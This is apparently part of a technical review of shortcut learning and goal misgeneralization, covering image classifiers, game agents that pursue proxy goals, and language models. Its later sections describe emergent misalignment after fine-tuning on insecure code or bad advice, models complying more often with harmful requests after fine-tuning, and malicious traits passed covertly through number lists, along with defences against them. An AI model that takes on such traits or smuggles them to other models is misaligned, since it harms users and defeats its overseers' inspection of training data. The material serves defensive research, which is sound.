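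In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved that the difficulty goes beyond this one penalty. They studied linear classifiers whose inputs contain a stable signal, a signal that varies between environments, and noise in very many dimensions. In some such problems, any method that separates the training data with a positive margin will, with at least 99% probability, produce a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in some possible environment. A good classifier that separates the data exists, but the data don't contain enough information to identify it.

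In simulations with few dimensions, IRM and several similar methods beat ordinary training. Their advantage disappeared as the number of dimensions grew and the classifiers began to fit all the training data.

Wald and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds when they penalized the classifier for missing waterbirds more often on one background than on the other. The penalty worked until the classifier had about 1,000 features and could fit every training image. They then trained one classifier for each background, combined the two outputs using only two adjustable weights, and applied the penalty at this second stage. This reduced the difference in miss rates by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. The restriction to two weights made the penalty effective because the second stage can't fit every image, which leaves errors for the penalty to act on.

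The penalty can also fail without a perfect fit. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that a predictor can incur almost no penalty by following the stable rule on nearly all its training data, yet behave like an ordinary network on inputs far from that data. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also finds the practical penalty unreliable and proposes a version that extrapolates beyond the training environments.

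### DomainBed and later comparisons

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for learning from several environments, and most reported gains over ordinary training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then built DomainBed, a benchmark that tests every method with the same networks, data splits and tuning budget. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialized methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), they compared 14 algorithms on seven image datasets and traced most of the earlier gains to inconsistent evaluation.

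Some newer methods modestly outperform ordinary training. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results for PACS, where networks train on three visual styles and are tested on a fourth. Ordinary training averages 83.8% accuracy, IRM 81.1%, and CORAL, which aligns the statistics of features across environments, 83.5%. Fishr, which aligns the variance of gradients, reaches 85.5%, and SAGM, which looks for flat regions of the loss, reaches 86.4%.

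The size of such gains depends on which parts of the network are frozen. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its method beat ordinary training by 2 to 4 points on three datasets when all methods used the same frozen image features. When the whole network was trained and photographs were the unfamiliar style, its method scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photographs are the easiest of the four styles, so the methods had little room to differ.

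Some comparisons also give the methods information from the test environment. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports better results than ordinary training on every real-image dataset it used, but it used images from the test environment to choose among training runs. The comparison is fair because ordinary training had the same help, but a designer wouldn't have such images for an environment no one has seen yet.

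Large-scale pretraining had not removed the problem by mid-2025. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about images with misleading cues, and the best vision-language model tested answered 37.9% of them correctly.

### Restricting what the network can use

Masking the background is the simplest structural approach. In the grey-background experiment, masking only the test images raised the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. Training on masked images as well raised it to 95.5%. Nearly all the gain came from having a mask for each new image, which marks where the bird is. Without masks at test time, the network trained on grey backgrounds scored only 75.2%, because it had not been trained to ignore real backgrounds.

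Another restriction makes the network score small patches separately and add up the scores, so it can't use the arrangement of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge showed in 2019 that such networks can still classify ImageNet photographs fairly well. The restriction excludes rules based on overall shape, but the network can still recognise rippled water from a single patch. Most ImageNet pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, show someone holding it, so a patch containing fingers can be good evidence for "tench". For Waterbirds, this restriction would probably exclude more of the intended rule than of the shortcut.

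*OccamNets*, which Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan introduced in 2022, build a softer preference into the architecture. The network has several exits at different depths, and training encourages it to classify each image at the earliest exit that gives the correct answer. Hard images can still go through all the layers. Another loss term discourages the network from using more of the image than it needs. In the paper's tests on deliberately biased datasets, OccamNets matched or beat specialized methods running on standard networks, without needing labels for the unwanted cue. The design helps when the object fills a small region and is easy to recognize. If the background is the easier cue, an early exit could favour it.

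In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network predicts named concepts, such as bill shape and wing colour, and a second part predicts the species from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues, who developed the approach in 2020, tested it on bird images whose backgrounds changed between training and testing. The model made fewer errors than a standard network, but it also had far more information, because people had labelled the concepts in the training data.

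The bottleneck works only if the concept values carry no information beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose that webbed feet and flat bills always occur together in the training birds. The first part of the network could give both concepts a probability of 0.9 for a bird on land, but 0.9 and 0.8 for the same bird on water. All of these probabilities round to the correct value, but the difference between the two concepts reveals the background, and the second part can use it. This passing of unwanted information through the concept values is called *concept leakage*. Training both parts together encourages it, because any signal in the concept values that helps predict the species lowers the species loss.

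Rounding each concept to "yes" or "no" removes the signal in this example, but it doesn't help if the network detects the concept from the wrong evidence. When nearly all web-footed birds appear on water, a network can predict "webbed feet" from the water, which moves the shortcut one step earlier, to the concept prediction.

### The same cue, projected out or penalized

Masks and concept labels give structural methods information that most penalties don't have. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares a structural method and a penalty that use the same information. Both methods start from a trained network and estimate a direction v in one layer's activations along which images with and without the unwanted cue differ.

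The structural method adds a projection that gives every image the same value along v, then retrains the later layers. The penalty leaves the activations alone and adds

λ(∇ₐf · v)²

to the loss, where a is the vector of activations. This is large if moving the activations along v would change the output f.

Delzer and Bender used nine datasets, including smiling faces with a watermark and tissue samples from two hospitals with different staining. Most of the datasets had only 800 training images, with eight in each of the smallest groups. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups in each dataset, then over the nine datasets.

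| Method | Extra information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 64.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Group labels | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Group labels | 71.3% |
| Projection | Group labels | 75.2% |
| Penalty on the same direction | Group labels | 78.9% |
| Retraining on altered images | Answers from an unbiased teacher | 84.1% |

The most accurate method generates altered images that change the network's prediction, then uses a teacher to check whether the true label has changed too. The teacher stands in for a human expert, but here it was a network trained on balanced data, which gave the method a great deal of extra information. Bender also helped to develop this method. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training images that the networks had usually already fitted.

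The penalty beat the projection on eight of the nine datasets. The projection is a hard constraint, but only on one estimated direction, v. If the cue also affects other directions, the later layers can still use it, and if v is partly wrong, the projection may remove useful information.

The penalty was also harder to tune. Delzer and Bender tried strengths from 0.1 to 10 million, and some runs took over 200 passes through the data, compared with at most 25 for the projection. They usually had only two validation images from each of the smallest groups to help them choose a strength. They also tried replacing the true group labels with labels found by a partly automated method, which worked for only five of the datasets. With those labels, the projection did better than the penalty on three of the five. On images of ovarian follicles, the penalty's accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below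 the uncorrected network's 72.5%, while the projection reached 78.3%.

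## Game agents that learn the wrong goal

When an image classifier relies on the wrong cue, it gives a wrong answer, but a game-playing agent can make a long series of skilful moves towards the wrong goal. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that this can happen even when the designers have specified the goal correctly.

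The agents in this section use *reinforcement learning*. An agent acts, the game gives it rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a *policy*. Two policies are training-equivalent if they earn the same reward in training but act differently elsewhere.

### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The researchers trained convolutional networks for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the far right, against a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally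 ignoring the coin. This happened with all ten random seeds.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their trained agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving right and jumped at random collected it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

Changing the training levels largely fixed the behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. "Go right" and "get the coin" were then no longer training-equivalent, because only getting the coin earned full reward on the altered levels.

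Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the end wall. They made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going all 114 times it reached the wall. The network has an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no significant difference to it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same reward.

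An agent can learn a proxy goal that matches the reward imperfectly. In another game, agents collected keys and earned reward only for opening chests with them. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. When moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to pursue keys partly because they came across keys more often than they earned reward.

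Their formal definition has two conditions: the agent earns low reward in the new setting, and its path looks more like the work of a goal-directed agent than of a fixed set of reactions. To check the second condition, they compare the path's average probability under many possible goals with its average probability under many simple reaction rules. In a small grid world, this method gave a path leading to the wrong place a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and gave a path that mostly wandered 7%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the first condition is still informal because Langosco and colleagues don't define how low the reward must be.

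### Colour, shape and the format of the input

In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of this preference to how images enter the network. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and offered them a green line and a yellow gem. Many chose the line, but others chose the gem, probably because they relied on the red grid, where a green line doesn't appear. Both objects appear in the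 green grid, so agents relying on that grid could choose between them by shape.

In a simpler version with black backgrounds, each agent's choice between a green and a red line accounted for about half the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line (R² = 0.56). The grid an agent happened to use was therefore an important cause of its preference, but not the only one. Some outcomes were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

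### Predicting goals from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a designer could predict such preferences from an agent's training. They trained 298 convolutional-network agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a different goal. Some mazes contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward.

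They tested each agent on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The set included one colour and two shapes that had never belonged to a goal. Since training had not covered these choices, the agents could have behaved erratically. To see if they did, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and set the probability of choosing A over B to

1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

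Under this formula, if an agent chooses A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C three times as often, it must choose A over C nine times as often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, so the agents' preferences were fairly coherent.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. The general preference for shape matches earlier findings about convolutional networks. It may have been easier to detect here because red, blue and green each used a separate input grid, whereas yellow and red overlap.

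Early goals also persisted, so an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. This resembles gradient starvation, in which one learned cue leaves little training signal for another.

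Brown and Young's predictive method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross".
2. Give each agent ten hidden numbers, w, and calculate an object's value as v = φ·Sw. The matrix S is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others.
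3. Turn values into choices. The probability of reaching a single object is p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the probabilities of reaching the first, the second and neither are in the ratio e^(v₁) : e^(v₂) : 1.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where p is the probability of reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming certain.
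5. For a second stage, continue from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the choices of real agents, and adjust S, τ and the common starting value of w to improve the match. These are 57 numbers in total.

Without a distractor, the gradient in step 4 is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ.

Training therefore moves w only in the direction Sᵀφ and stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. The fitted τ of 0.698 gives a final value of 1.43, or an 81% chance of reaching the goal. With the other fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross a value of 0.57 and a red diamond a value of −0.94. The model predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross in 82% of the cases where it reaches either object. After training on a red diamond, the model predicts that the agent will slightly prefer a red cross to a blue diamond, choosing it in 55% of such cases.

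A simplified case shows why early goals persist. Suppose that all features start at zero, learn equally fast and don't affect each other, and that training stops when the goal's value is 1.4.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |

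Nothing in the second stage reduces the value of diamonds, since none are present. Red already supplies half the value required for the red cross, so "cross" gains only half as much as it would without the first stage.

Brown and Young measured the average mismatch between predicted and actual choices as a KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Their model scored 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. A version that used only the last training stage scored 0.204, so the earlier stage mattered. A version that left out the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. Order had a visible effect when two goals shared a feature, but it explained little of the overall variation. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than chance, scoring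 0.185 compared with 0.378.

Brown and Young used one type of network and one random seed per agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found large differences between seeds, which suggests that the model predicts the typical result of a training history better than it predicts the result for any particular agent. The model also doesn't change what an agent learns, but a designer could use it to choose goals or training stages that favour the intended feature.

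### Changing the network, the loss or the instructions

Removing the shortcut from the input is harder in these games than in the two-feature problem. Grey images would remove colour, but an agent in CoinRun has to move right to play at all, and a maze agent needs to know its position. Showing the goal more clearly isn't enough either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), agents received the maze as a grid of yes-or-no values instead of an image, and many still learned to go to a corner rather than to the cheese.

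The closest thing to an auxiliary loss is an extra reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used one in a maze where the cheese appeared within a region at the upper right. They paused training and ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and a separate model learned to predict its preferences. Training then continued in the original mazes with the reward

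λR̂ + (1 − λ)R,

where R is the original reward and R̂ is the learned one.

With λ = 1, which replaces the original reward completely, the agents for seven of the ten region sizes did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The new reward didn't help at the smallest size, where the cheese was always in the corner, probably because going to the corner always meant reaching the cheese, so there was nothing to penalize. With λ = 0.5, the new reward also made no difference for regions smaller than size 4. The method's success depended partly on GPT-4's comparisons of runs in mazes outside the training set, so the extra reward added new information as well as a preference.

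Armstrong and colleagues adapted the idea of training several models to differ. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, used 50 unrewarded CoinRun levels with the coin moved to produce two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of test levels, compared with 59.1% for ordinary training. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without the human choice, collected it in 65.4%. As with the diverse image classifiers, finding the intended rule required information from outside the training set.

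Designers can also describe the goal in words. Starace's (2023) master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, explored this idea in BabyAI, a simulated world where agents follow instructions such as "go to the key". The reasoning is that a sentence can name the object that matters, while a number conveys little about the intended task. But the agent also has to learn what the sentence means. If the coin is always on the right when the instruction is "get the coin", the agent could learn that the phrase means "go right". Language should help most when the agent has already learned the word "coin" in settings where coins appear in many places.

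The results on input formats show that small design choices affect which goal an agent learns, and the results with the extra reward show that a soft method can help. However, none of these studies compares a penalty with an architectural constraint on the same game, so they don't show which approach works better.

### Training on levels chosen for high regret

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests looking for training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate this search using *regret*, which is the return (total discounted reward) of the best policy on a level minus the return of the current policy. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere. An adversary that seeks high regret will therefore pick those levels, even if the designer never thought of the corner as a proxy. The agent trains to minimize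 its regret on the levels the adversary picks, an objective called *minimax expected regret*.

The theory starts from the fact that real training finds only approximately optimal policies. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the proxy fails on a share α of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy then loses at most α in average return. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it may stop at this one when α is no larger than ε. With α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, for example, a policy that always runs to the corner is within the tolerance.

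Under minimax regret, the adversary can put all its weight on the 0.1% of levels where the proxy fails, so the same policy may have a regret close to 1. In the theorem's main setting, the agent can see the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including any mix used after training. Choosing levels by low reward would not give the same guarantee, because the adversary could keep picking mazes that no agent can solve, where regret is zero.

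This is similar to group DRO, which trains an image classifier on its worst group, except that the adversary doesn't need group labels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with two adversaries in three maze games. The simpler adversary stores high-regret levels and replays them, while ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best possible return, for which the researchers used either the highest return seen so far on the level or the exact value from a program that solved the maze.

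When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned to find it only if about 10% of those levels had it elsewhere. With either adversary, 1% was enough. Agents trained with random sampling also needed about 10% of levels to distinguish the goal from the proxy in a version of the keys game, but only 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

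The practical methods don't match the theorem. ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the keys game when it had to estimate regret from past returns. Agents rarely achieved high returns by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated the best possible return there, and therefore the regret. The adversaries also failed when no training level separated the goals, unless ACCEL's edits could create one. Designers must be able to train on the levels that separate the goals and give correct rewards there.

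### Are biases only tie-breakers?

One common account of goal misgeneralization is that training selects policies that maximize reward, and inductive bias only decides which of those the network learns. Close study of a maze-solving network has led to an objection. The network was trained with the cheese at random places in the top-right 5-by-5 region, so going to the corner didn't maximize reward. The objection is that if reward took strict priority, the agent should have learned to go to the cheese. Yet when the cheese was outside that region, the agent didn't reliably go to either the cheese or the corner. It seemed to have several goals, whose influence depended on the situation, such as how close the cheese was. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, likewise found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals,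 often for no apparent reason.

The maze result is good evidence against the idea that training picks a single reward-maximizing goal, but weaker evidence against the tie-breaker account of policies. A policy that heads for the top right and then goes to any nearby cheese can collect the full reward in every training maze and still fail when the cheese is far away. Nait El Barj and Sautory's agents earned the maximum average reward in training at every region size.

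Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the objection stronger support. Even when 1% of training levels had the cheese away from the corner, training on randomly sampled levels still produced agents that did badly on levels generated the same way as that 1%. These agents gave up reward that was available in training, so training had not simply picked between goals that earned equal reward. The tests of simplicity bias showed the same pattern in networks that relied on the simplest cue when harder ones were more reliable.

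Perhaps few researchers hold the strict tie-breaker view, since a policy that memorized every training level would also maximize reward. Training is better described as trading reward against ease of learning. A few examples that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy may therefore not be enough, even though they make the intended goal the only one that earns full reward. The examples have to influence training enough to outweigh the bias towards the proxy, or the designer has to change the bias as well.

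## Language models fine-tuned on harmful advice: penalties and blocked directions

A language model can learn a broader lesson than its examples require, just as a game agent can learn the wrong goal from levels that fit several goals. Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a few thousand examples of one kind. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

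Fine-tuning a language model on bad advice also causes misalignment beyond the subject of the advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Between 27% and 35% of their answers to prompts on other subjects were misaligned.

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn the narrow lesson "give bad medical advice" or the broad lesson "behave badly". Both fit the training data because every example is medical. Small changes to the data can alter which lesson the model learns. According to *TAME* (2026), presenting insecure code as teaching material largely prevented models trained on it from becoming broadly misaligned.

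Soligo and colleagues found that the broad lesson is easier to learn. As Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues explain in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026), it needs smaller weight changes and gives a more stable solution. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that it reaches a lower loss, so the two lessons are not perfectly training-equivalent. In modular addition, weight decay led networks to the intended method because that method needed smaller weights, but here a general preference for small weight changes would tend to favour the broad, unintended lesson.

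The model may also have most of what it needs to misbehave across many subjects before fine-tuning starts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found several features that correspond to a misaligned character, and a "toxic persona" feature controlled the misaligned behaviour most strongly. Fine-tuning can presumably strengthen an existing character more easily than it can teach the model to misbehave on only one subject.

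The effect is less uniform than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

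### Staying close to the original model

The simplest soft method penalizes the fine-tuned model for departing from the original. It minimizes

L + λ D_KL(p_new ‖ p_old),

where L is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The *KL divergence*, D_KL, is the average of log(p_new/p_old) over the new model's outputs. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every next word and grows as they diverge.

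This penalty discourages any answer to which the original model gave a low probability, whether harmful or useful. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, the training data always contain the first, and the original model gave that answer probability q. The table shows the new probability of the first answer that minimizes the total loss.

| Original probability q | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
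| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 1 in a million | 69% | 9% |

With the small penalty, the model learns the first answer almost fully if that answer started out unlikely, but not if its probability started out close to zero. If each word of a ten-word answer had a probability of 69%, the model would produce the whole answer correctly only about 2% of the time.

The penalty's effect depends largely on which prompts it uses. Kaczér and colleagues calculate the divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves, so their penalty discourages the model from learning the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues calculate it on separate prompts where the model should keep behaving as before. Their penalty leaves the model free to change on medical questions, but it can protect other behaviour only as far as the separate prompts represent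 it.

A *feature-distance penalty* compares the models' internal activations instead of their outputs. Kaczér and colleagues used a version called LDIFS, which minimizes

L + λ‖x_new − x_old‖²,

where x joins the activation vectors from every fifth layer, at every word, into one long vector. This treats all directions of change alike, although only a few may be responsible for the misalignment.

### Penalties on chosen internal directions

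Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalize only the changes that seem to cause the misalignment. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare the original model with one that has already become misaligned and select the features whose average activity changed most. They then test each candidate by intervention. A feature passes if strengthening it makes the original model misbehave and reversing its change repairs the misaligned model. They keep 20 of the features that pass.

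During a new round of fine-tuning, let z_k be the activity of feature k and z_k⁰ its activity in the original model on the same text. The penalty for each word of the answer is

Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

over the features that rise with misalignment, plus the mirror-image sum over those that fall. If a harmful feature had an activity of 2 in the original model, raising it to 2.5 costs 0.25, while lowering it to 1 costs nothing.

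Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on bad financial advice. Without the penalty, 40% of its answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21%, and a weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. When they also froze the layers above the penalized one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

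The features found with financial advice also worked for six other kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and insecure code. At a weight of 13,000, the penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93% across the six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models gave the intended bad advice about 4% less often. Penalizing random features had little or no effect, which is good evidence that the choice of features matters.

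In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a different problem. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on harmless mathematics, code and reasoning, and the models then complied with harmful requests about twice as often. A simple classifier could still use the models' activations to tell whether a request was harmful with about 98% accuracy. Like the bird classifiers that recognized birds but relied on the background, the models still had the relevant information but acted on it less often.

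To find a safety direction s, Zhu and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations for refusing and for complying, using 520 harmful prompts. If h is a layer's activation vector, the penalty is

γ × the average over chosen layers of [(h_new − h_old) · s]².

| | Harmful requests fulfilled, 3B | Science questions correct, 3B | Harmful requests fulfilled, 7B | Science questions correct, 7B |
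|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.0% | 29.7% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 20.3% | 28.6% | 25.3% | 35.7% |
| Fine-tuned with penalty | 10.0% | 25.9% | 11.3% | 31.3% |

The penalty restored safety, but both models ended slightly worse at graduate-level science questions than before fine-tuning. Competition mathematics scores changed little, apart from one improvement for the larger model. Zhu and colleagues found the original problem, in which safety worsens while reasoning holds up, only in these two models. Larger Qwen models and similar-sized models from two other families did not meet their criterion for it.

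### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up an unwanted trait from training data that contain no visible trace of it. For example, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it produce lists of numbers. A "student" copy of the same original model, trained only on those lists, then often names owls as its favourite animal. A malicious teacher can pass on malice in the same way, and inspecting the data wouldn't reveal it.

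*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces this to many small updates in a consistent direction. The teacher's numbers are, on average, slightly more probable under the owl instruction than under a neutral one. Training the student on any single list has little effect, but the updates add up.

To measure the drift, they ask the student a fixed set of questions and record the log-probabilities ℓ of the possible answers. A fixed set of weights w turns these into one number, c = w · (ℓ_new − ℓ_old). Their *corridor* penalty is

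λ[max(0, c − τ)² + max(0, −τ − c)²].

Between −τ and τ there is no penalty, so ordinary small fluctuations cost nothing. Outside that range, the penalty pushes the student back.

The table compares the corridor with the KL penalty on a Qwen model that learned from a malicious teacher. Task accuracy is the model's accuracy on the number lists.

| Training | Malicious responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
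| No penalty | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.6% | 93.4% |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Corridor | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Strengthening the KL penalty steadily reduced malicious responses but also lowered accuracy on the trained task. The penalty reduced malicious responses more than the corridor did only when it was strong enough to lower accuracy by about 12 points. The corridor lowered accuracy less, probably because learning the numbers requires hardly any movement along c. Even so, accuracy fell by about 4 points with the corridor in a Llama model trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers.

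The corridor penalty reduces how often the Qwen student names owls, but controlling the owl direction may not be the whole reason. The student named owls in 15.4% of its answers with no penalty and in 2.0% with the corridor. In a control experiment, a corridor along an unrelated direction barely helped (13.0%), but one built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled lowered the rate to 2.6%, even though it left considerable drift along the real owl direction.

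### Restrictions on what fine-tuning can change

Liu and colleagues also tried a harder version of the corridor that uses the same measurement. Let Δ be the change that the optimizer proposes for the weights and g the gradient of c. The predicted change in c is g · Δ. If this would take c outside the corridor, the method replaces Δ with

Δ − g(g · Δ − a)/‖g‖²,

where a is the change that would bring c exactly to the edge. This is the smallest correction that does so, assuming c changes linearly over one step. The table shows the four cases where ordinary training clearly passed on the animal preference.

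| Student and animal | No defence | Corridor penalty | Corrected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 15.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, tiger | 22.3% | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen, whale | 26.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Llama, owl | 17.8% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

The penalty and the restriction each did better in two cases, and the results without a defence varied widely between seeds. Both methods kept the final drift close to zero. Both lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points for Llama with tigers, the only case where Liu and colleagues report the loss for both. Using a hard restriction instead of a penalty doesn't seem to matter much when both act on the same measured quantity. This fits the argument that a penalty approaches a constraint as its weight grows.

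*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the activations during training. If v is an unwanted direction of length 1, each activation vector h becomes

h − (h · v)v.

The part of h along v is now always zero, so training can't lower the loss by strengthening it. But the model can still learn the broad lesson through a direction the researchers haven't found. The projection in bird classifiers had the same weakness.

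*Gradient routing* limits which weights each training example can change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the gradients that pass through chosen parts of the network by a mask m. With m = 1, an example trains that part normally, and with m = 0, it doesn't train it through that route. The mask affects only learning, so it doesn't change the output the network computes for the example.

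Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one entry of its activation vectors across a range of layers. That entry also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those words to it. They call this *absorption*. In another experiment, they routed material from children's stories about trees and forests to extra neurons, then deleted the neurons. When they had labelled only some of the forest stories, this removed the model's knowledge of forests better than filtering out the labelled stories and training from scratch.

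Cloud and colleagues published gradient routing before anyone had described emergent misalignment, and Azarbal and colleagues list it among the methods still to try on the problem. But if all the bad medical advice trains one region of the network, absorption may gather the broad lesson there along with the narrow one. Designers could then only keep or delete both lessons together, and would need some other data to separate them.

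A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, restricts the size and form of the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix W. Fine-tuning keeps W fixed, learns two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a square weight matrix with 3,584 rows has about 12.8 million entries, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 7,168. A rank-1 adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the layer's output, and the multiple depends on the input.

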